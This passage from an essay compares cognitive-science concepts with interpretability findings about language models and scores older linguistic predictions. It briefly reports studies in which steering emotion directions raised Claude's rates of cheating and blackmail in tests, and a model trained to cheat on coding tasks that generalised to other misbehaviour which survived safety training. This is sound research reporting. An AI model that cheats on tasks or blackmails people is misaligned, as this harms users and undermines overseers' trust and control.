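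We can describe most of this mechanism without the concept of belief. The model could also use the first two lookups to answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?" Belief is relevant only to the label for who can see whom. If "belief" is the right word for what this label controls, changing the label should alter the model's answer about what Bob thinks is in the cup, but not its answer about what the cup contains. If we described the mechanism only in terms of labels and lookups, we would not know to compare those two answers.

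The model also tracks other people's beliefs, which isn't the same as having beliefs of its own. A person's beliefs guide what that person does, but Bob's belief about the bottle affects only the model's answers about Bob.

### Emotion concepts

A human emotion involves a feeling, changes in the body and a tendency to act in certain ways. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied a counterpart of only the tendency to act. They found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent concepts such as desperation across many contexts. Changing these directions changed Claude's preferences and its rates of cheating on tasks and of blackmail in test scenarios.

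This goes beyond the neutral description, because a direction that only tracked emotional vocabulary would change how Claude writes but would have no reason to affect whether it cheats. Still, the experiments are better evidence that Claude represents the concept of desperation than that it is desperate. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a third person or Claude's own character. In stories, desperate people do desperate things, and a model that has learned this could act accordingly when the concept is active.

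Butlin and colleagues add that thinking of something as bad doesn't itself feel bad, and that many researchers believe human emotions depend on representations of the body. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a comment from a Stanford neuroscience lab, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a model can teach us about those in brains.

### Induction heads and episodic memory

In a free-recall experiment, people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall one that was next to it on the list, more often the word after it than the word before. Psychologists explain this with the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR. Each word goes into memory together with a context that changes gradually:

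$$c_i=\rho\,c_{i-1}+\beta\,c_i^{\text{in}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the context at word $i$, $c_i^{\text{in}}$ is what the word itself contributes, and $\rho$ and $\beta$ determine how much of the old context remains. Recalling a word brings back its context, which resembles the contexts of neighbouring words and so helps the person recall them too.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, by Li Ji-An and colleagues, compares the contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model of human episodic memory with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Both use an item to find its earlier context, then move to a neighbouring item. Ji-An and colleagues found heads that behaved like CMR, often in the middle and late layers, with biases qualitatively similar to those of people. The effects of removing these heads suggested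 that they contribute to in-context learning.

CMR predicts that attention should spread over several neighbouring tokens and favour the later ones. The simpler description, "find the same token and copy the next one", does not predict this. The removal experiment is weaker evidence for the construct, because removing the heads should also harm in-context learning if they simply copy tokens.

Dehaene and Naccache, on the other hand, list the lack of an episodic memory among the differences between Claude and people, since a conversation leaves no lasting change in Claude's connections. The two positions are compatible because Ji-An and colleagues compared how people and models retrieve items from a sequence, while Dehaene and Naccache mean a lasting record of one's own past. "Episodic memory" covers both in people, but only sequence retrieval has a counterpart in the attention heads.

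### A map of cognitive functions

The other studies each start from one construct, while *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for covering many at once. The method groups sparse features into "parcels", analogous to the regions into which neuroscientists divide the brain, and links each parcel to functions in a cognitive atlas. It then arranges the parcels in levels from perception and representation to abstraction and application. Its developers also use it to analyse model failures and to compare models with the human cortex, but they say explicitly that this implies no biological equivalence.

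The atlas supplies the functions, so a link between a parcel and a function is a hypothesis, like a label on a single feature. If a parcel's link to working memory is correct, for example, the parcel should matter more as a task requires the model to hold more items, and disabling it should have little effect on similarly difficult tasks that don't require holding any.

The most concrete success has been in improving classical theories of decision-making. The developers found signs of particular strategies inside models that were simulating human choices, and used them to revise the theories. The revised theories fitted behaviour better on data not used in the revision. Cognitive categories can therefore suggest useful ideas about decisions even if they don't match the model's own divisions.

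### Is it the network or the character?

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* recounts that Claude once told Anthropic staff it would deliver snacks in person "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie". Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain such behaviour by distinguishing the network from a character it plays. The network learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, as it learns to predict text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users interact with the Assistant, which is roughly like a character in a story the network is writing.

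On this view, psychological terms apply to the Assistant in the way that "jealous" applies to Othello. The word helps us predict what Othello will do next without implying that Shakespeare was jealous. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend reasoning about the Assistant in human terms, and suggest adding good examples of AI characters to the training text.

The emotion directions fit this account well, since the Assistant shares them with every other character. The Assistant has a more special position in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude before and after it was trained as an assistant, on a message from a user who had taken a dangerous dose of Tylenol. While still reading the message, the trained model had "unsafe" and "dangerous" in its J-space, where the earlier version had "pain" and "feels". When they told the model not to think about something while it copied a sentence,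 "damn" appeared in the J-space in 82 per cent of trials with the trained model and 30 per cent with the earlier version. They tentatively interpret this as the Assistant noticing its own failure.

The persona selection model also helps to explain how training on one behaviour can change others. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in ways that nobody had trained. Saying only that the training rewarded certain coding tricks doesn't predict this. It makes more sense if the training favoured the kind of character who cheats. But later safety training made the model behave well in conversation while it continued to misbehave in programming tasks. This fits the explanation less well, because we would expect a dishonest character to be dishonest in conversation too.

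The rival view is that the network has an alien psychology of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. Its proponents often call the network a "shoggoth", after the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. If they are right, "belief" and "fear" describe the mask, and xeno-representations, for which people have no adequate concepts, may drive the network.

Some of Claude's processing, such as how it adds numbers, differs from the Assistant's account of it. This doesn't show that the network has an alien mind, because it could differ from a person in almost every mechanism and still have no goals apart from those of the characters it simulates. To support the view that it does have an alien mind, researchers would need to find goals that persist whichever character the network plays and that none of those characters would have.

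Gurnee and colleagues found no consistent point of view in the J-space before assistant training, which is weak evidence against a hidden self. They add that it is hard to say what a self independent of any character would look like in the J-space. The Jacobian lens is also poorly suited to finding one because it can only show concepts that correspond to a token in the model's vocabulary.

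## How well did linguistics and cognitive science predict what is inside?

Cognitive scientists argued about what neural networks could do long before large language models existed. Those early claims are worth checking because a theory deserves more credit for a prediction made in advance than for a category that fits afterwards. Some of the claims are about people and have little bearing on transformers. For others, it is hard to say what result would have proved them wrong.

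### Symbols and the past tense

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining thought with networks of simple units. They argued that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", a property of thought they called systematicity. If thoughts are built from symbols, this is easy to explain, because both thoughts contain the same three symbols in a different arrangement. Connectionist theories weren't committed to such a "language of thought", so they gave no reason for the two abilities to go together.

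As *Systematicity redux* explains, Fodor and Pylyshyn posed a dilemma. Either connectionism can't explain systematicity, and is an inadequate theory of the mind, or it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, and isn't an alternative to one. They could therefore accept a perfectly systematic network, provided that researchers found symbols inside it. People often remember the argument as a prediction that networks without built-in symbols can't be systematic, which has done badly as a prediction about behaviour. Nobody builds a language of thought into a transformer, yet current models routinely put familiar names and verbs into new combinations.

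The findings are mixed. A Llama 3 model tracks the characters in a story with labels that it can match and look up, much as a program uses variables. But the filler-gap directions in Pythia worked much less well when the filler changed from a person to a thing, whereas a classical symbol should work the same way whatever it stands for.

The two sides also disagreed about what would settle the question. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that connectionists had never given up structured representations and had tried many times to put them into networks. Others offered particular networks as counterexamples, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether these met the challenge.

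Rumelhart and McClelland's *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* offered a network as an alternative to the idea that children learn a rule such as "add -ed". The network associated the sounds of a verb's stem with those of its past tense, without an explicit rule. In the other famous attack of 1988, Pinker and Prince argued that the network was a poor account of how people learn and represent the past tense.

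A transformer that writes "walked" and "went" correctly is no evidence against Pinker and Prince's argument. In a letter about the paper, they denied ever having claimed that such networks couldn't learn the rule in principle. They wanted to know which theory of human psychology was true, and thought one could find out only by examining what people learn and how they learn it. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back over 25 years of research on the past tense, credit the original chapter with stimulating a great deal of it, though that doesn't show the chapter was right.

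### Turning statements into questions

Linguists have a more specific argument about learning from text. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front. For a simpler sentence like "The dog will bark", moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the auxiliary of the main clause both give the right result. For the longer sentence, the first-auxiliary rule gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?", which no child says. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few sentences that distinguish the two rules to learn the right one from them, and must be born with a preference for rules based on structure. A learner that has only strings of words and no such preference should choose the simpler first-auxiliary rule.

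In 2018, recurrent networks trained by McCoy and colleagues learned the linear rule, as the argument predicts. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers on the same dataset to predict each next word, and these learned the structural rule. Futrell and Mahowald interpret this as Bayesian learning from indirect evidence. The text need not contain a sentence that rules out the linear rule, because a grammar with phrases may describe the text as a whole more compactly than one without.

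The prediction that learners trained on strings prefer linear rules was right about one kind of training but wrong about the kind that language models actually get, so it is false as a general claim. The result still supports linguists' use of the main clause as a category, because the rule that the transformers learned refers to it, but it counts against the theory of how learners acquire that category. The data were artificial and English-like, and Futrell and Mahowald concede that large models sometimes parse sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people seem to.

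### Parts of speech first, meaning last

Hand-written language software often labelled each word's part of speech first, then worked out the syntax, then the meaning. In 2019, Tenney, Das and Pavlick trained probes on the layers of BERT and reported finding the same order in the model. Parts of speech became readable in the earliest layers, syntactic relations somewhat later, and links between expressions that refer to the same thing later still.

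Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the evidence in 2022 and found no conclusive support for such a neat separation. They found stronger regularities when they also considered token position, training stage and random seed.

Even if the order were well established, it would count only modestly in favour of linguistics. Three stages can come in six orders, so a random guess has a one-in-six chance of being right. Someone who knew no linguistics could do better than that, because any network that builds complicated features out of simple ones should tend to finish the simple ones first. A word's part of speech usually depends on the word and its neighbours, while the reference of "she" may depend on something several sentences back. The evidence also comes from probes rather than interventions, and the researchers made the claim only after taking the measurements, when they noticed a resemblance to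 existing software.

### Separate machinery for language and thought

Neuroscientists have identified areas of the human brain that respond strongly to sentences but much less to sums or computer code. People with damage confined to these areas can have severe trouble with language and still do arithmetic. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), by Kyle Mahowald and colleagues, applies a similar distinction to models. It separates formal competence, which is getting the form of language right, including word forms, syntax and word meanings, from functional competence, which is using language to achieve something. Functional competence may require reasoning, knowledge of the world or an understanding of other people's minds.

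Models at the time were good at linguistic form but much less reliable at reasoning. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that they might improve if the two abilities were as separate as they are in the brain. Designers could build in the separation, or it could emerge in training. This is more a proposal than a prediction, because either result would fit it. A lack of separate machinery could explain the models' poor reasoning, and finding such machinery would make the brain's arrangement look like a general principle.

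AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for language-selective units with a test that neuroscientists use on people. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, and selected the units that most favoured the sentences in their responses. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the top 1 per cent is about 1,300 of 131,072 units. When they set these units to zero, the models stopped writing coherently. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", one of them wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When they instead set the same number of randomly chosen units to zero, it finished the sentence normally.

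The comparison with brain damage fails here, because someone who has lost language may still be able to do sums, but a model that outputs only "foolfoolfool" presumably can't. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) suggests another explanation for the collapse. Some neurons have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A method that looks for large differences in activation will tend to pick these neurons, and even storing their values imprecisely can ruin a model.

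The method also worked less well beyond language. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for reasoning in only three of ten models and for social inference in only four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) then tested the method on 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images. It looked for units for understanding other minds by contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs, and for units for mathematics by contrasting hard sums with easy ones. Removing the selected units did not hurt performance significantly more than removing random ones. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the units that responded *least* hurt performance the most. The units selected with sums even mattered more for questions about beliefs than those selected with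 belief stories.

Hanna and colleagues compared whole circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their formal tasks included agreement and the plurals of invented nouns ("one trult, two trults"). Their functional tasks included naming a capital city and remembering which object is in which box. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. They then measured how many connections two circuits share, as a fraction of all the connections in either:

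$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|C_1\cap C_2|}{|C_1\cup C_2|}$$

The median overlap between the circuits for one formal and one functional task was 0.11, the same as for two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 (20/180). For two formal tasks, the median was 0.15, or about 26 shared connections. The brain's language areas respond to both syntax and word meaning, so a model organised in the same way should show far more sharing among formal tasks.

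The picture changed when they ran one task's circuit on another task. They scored it by

$$F=\frac{m_C-m_\emptyset}{m-m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the whole model's performance, $m_C$ is the circuit's, and $m_\emptyset$ is the model's performance on an altered input that calls for a different answer. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 or 0.05 across the divide, depending on the direction. All these scores are low. Still, the formal tasks formed a group of their own, and the grouping was clearer when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from neurons or whole components instead of connections.

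The most favourable evidence is also the newest. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers. For every neuron $i$ in the feed-forward layers, they estimated its effect on the answer as

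$$\text{attribution}_i=(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\nabla_i\mathcal{L}$$

The difference in brackets is how much the neuron's activation changes between the two problems. The gradient $\nabla_i\mathcal{L}$ is how sensitive the model's preference for the right answer is to that neuron. A neuron needs both a large change and a large gradient to get a high score.

Han and colleagues compared the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent between tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent between tasks in different domains. For sets of equal size, this means that roughly 23 of every 100 neurons were shared within a domain and 6 between domains. They then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with their values from the alternative problem, and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points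 on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. When the replaced neurons came from language tasks, accuracy fell by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point in the remaining domains. This is much closer to the effects of brain damage in people than the collapse in the earlier study was, and it doesn't depend on setting neurons to zero.

Language neurons were also the only type of the four to appear in the early layers. This gives some support to a coarser version of the old pipeline, in which language comes before reasoning. GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, showed only the broad division between language and everything else, so the finer divisions probably don't come just from differences in vocabulary.

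The choice of tasks probably made the separation look sharper than it is. The arithmetic tasks include the same kinds of sum in digits and in words, and the language tasks include several versions of agreement between a noun and the word before it. Such close relatives should share neurons whatever the brain is like. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested many of their tasks on human brains, so some of the assignments to brain networks are educated guesses. One result is more interesting because intuition might have suggested otherwise. Computer code looks like a language, but in people it mainly engages the network for demanding reasoning, and in the models, too, it shared many neurons with mathematics. (Some of the code tasks contained arithmetic, which may account for part of this.)

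The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that formal tasks share something that reasoning tasks lack, and neither found a single language network that handles every formal task in the same way. Han and colleagues found a much sharper separation, but they used larger, instruction-tuned models, more tasks and a different unit of comparison, any of which could explain the difference.

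### Impossible languages

Linguists have invented "impossible" languages, with rules that no human language seems to have. In 2023, Chomsky and two colleagues wrote that systems like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training models on English and on altered versions of it, and found that the models learned real English more efficiently.

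Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that the hardest version was English with its words in random order, which has no structure to learn. The next hardest used a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length, which amounts to learning many languages at once. The models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, cite two other studies with results like their own and one with a more mixed result. They think learning a language is a matter of degree for people too. The claim that models learn possible and impossible languages with equal facility is therefore wrong as a general statement, but the models' preferences only partly match the ones linguists attribute to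 people. The dispute is also about how fast models learn, and a model could learn a language at a human-like rate without containing anything like a human grammar.

### Lists and trees

Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, derives a claim about the inside of transformers from their design. He starts from the format of a representation, meaning the operations that can be performed on it and what they leave unchanged. A list has an order, unlike a set, and a tree has more structure still because it groups items inside other items. Klein takes cognitive science to have shown that human language needs something richer than a list, and argues that a transformer's residual stream is at most a list.

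His argument uses two mathematical facts. In a transformer $T$ where every position can attend to every other, reordering the input vectors $X$ simply reorders the output in the same way:

$$T(P_\pi X)=P_\pi T(X)$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the reordering. The network's operations therefore treat the tokens as an unordered bag, and word order matters only because the model adds information about position to each token's vector. In a model that predicts the next word, positions can attend only backwards. What such a model computes for the first $n$ tokens doesn't change when more tokens follow:

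$$T(X_{[n]})\approx T(X)_{[n]}$$

Klein's example is the pair "To fish, you need a rod" and "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, but only the later words show which. The model's vectors at "fish" are the same in both sentences, and the later words don't change them. Klein thinks this prevents the model from building a tree, because a parser has to attach later words to earlier ones.

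The mathematics is right, but the conclusion is doubtful. The same limit applies to a human listener, whose brain activity at "fish" can't depend on words not yet spoken. The listener settles how to read "fish" after hearing more words, and a transformer can do the same by storing the new analysis at a later position. Klein acknowledges this possibility and calls his argument "not an entirely knockdown" one. He objects that every later position would then have to carry complete information about the structure so far, and he sees no obvious mechanism for that. But a position may not need to carry everything, since attention heads can retrieve information from earlier positions.

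Klein accepts that transformers represent facts about linguistic structure, and denies only that their representations have that structure themselves. Recovering a syntactic tree with a probe is therefore not enough to refute him. A better test would be to intervene on a whole phrase and see whether everything that depends on it changes accordingly. Klein archived the paper as a draft he wasn't entirely happy with, though he stands by the general argument. He confines the argument to very simple models, with examples from OpenAI's first GPT.

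### Keeping a fair score

Any count of successes and failures would depend heavily on which predictions are included, and vague predictions are hard to prove wrong. If finding a separation between grammar and reasoning in a model counts as a success for neuroscience, then finding no separation in a model that reasons well should count as a failure, and researchers have to say so before they look.

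Failures also tend to go unpublished. Suppose 20 teams look for a brain-like module that doesn't exist, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one team gets one is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent, and that team is the most likely to write a paper. Jamaa and colleagues deserve credit for publishing a negative result about a method that two of them had helped to develop.

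A theory also has an advantage when its supporters design the test. Evelina Fedorenko, whose work established much of what neuroscientists know about the brain's language areas, is an author of both the 2023 proposal and the 2026 study that supports it. The result could still be right, but it would be better if someone who expects the proposal to fail designed the next set of tasks. The shared mechanism for filler-gap constructions is a stronger success, because linguists had grouped these constructions using only evidence from humans. But nobody predicted induction heads, and a search that starts from human categories will seldom find mechanisms of that kind.

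Scoring these predictions can also be unfair to linguists and psychologists. Several of the failed claims were about what networks could not do or learn, and their failure is no reason to stop describing models with human categories. If a transformer learns to move the auxiliary of the main clause without an innate grammar, that counts against Chomsky's argument about learning, but it also makes the category "main clause" more useful for explaining the transformer.

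| Claim | Source | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks can be systematic only by implementing a language of thought | Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988 | Behaviour of transformers; mechanisms that look up labels | Unsettled; the popular version, that networks can't be systematic, has failed |
| The past-tense network is a poor account of human learning | Pinker and Prince, 1988 | Evidence about people | Transformers don't test it |
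| Learners from strings prefer linear rules | Chomsky's argument about learning | McCoy and colleagues, 2018; Ahuja and colleagues, 2025 | Held for recurrent networks, failed for transformers trained on next-word prediction |
| Layers go from parts of speech to syntax to meaning | Tenney and colleagues, 2019 | Probes of BERT | Made after the measurements; disputed |
| Grammar and reasoning use separate machinery | *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* | AlKhamissi and colleagues; Hanna and colleagues; Han and colleagues | Partly supported, most clearly in large models; no uniform language network |
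| Models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones | Chomsky and colleagues, 2023 | Kallini and colleagues, 2024, and later studies | False for some, nearly true for others |
| Transformers represent language as a list at most | Klein, 2025 | No direct test yet | Open; the argument has a gap |
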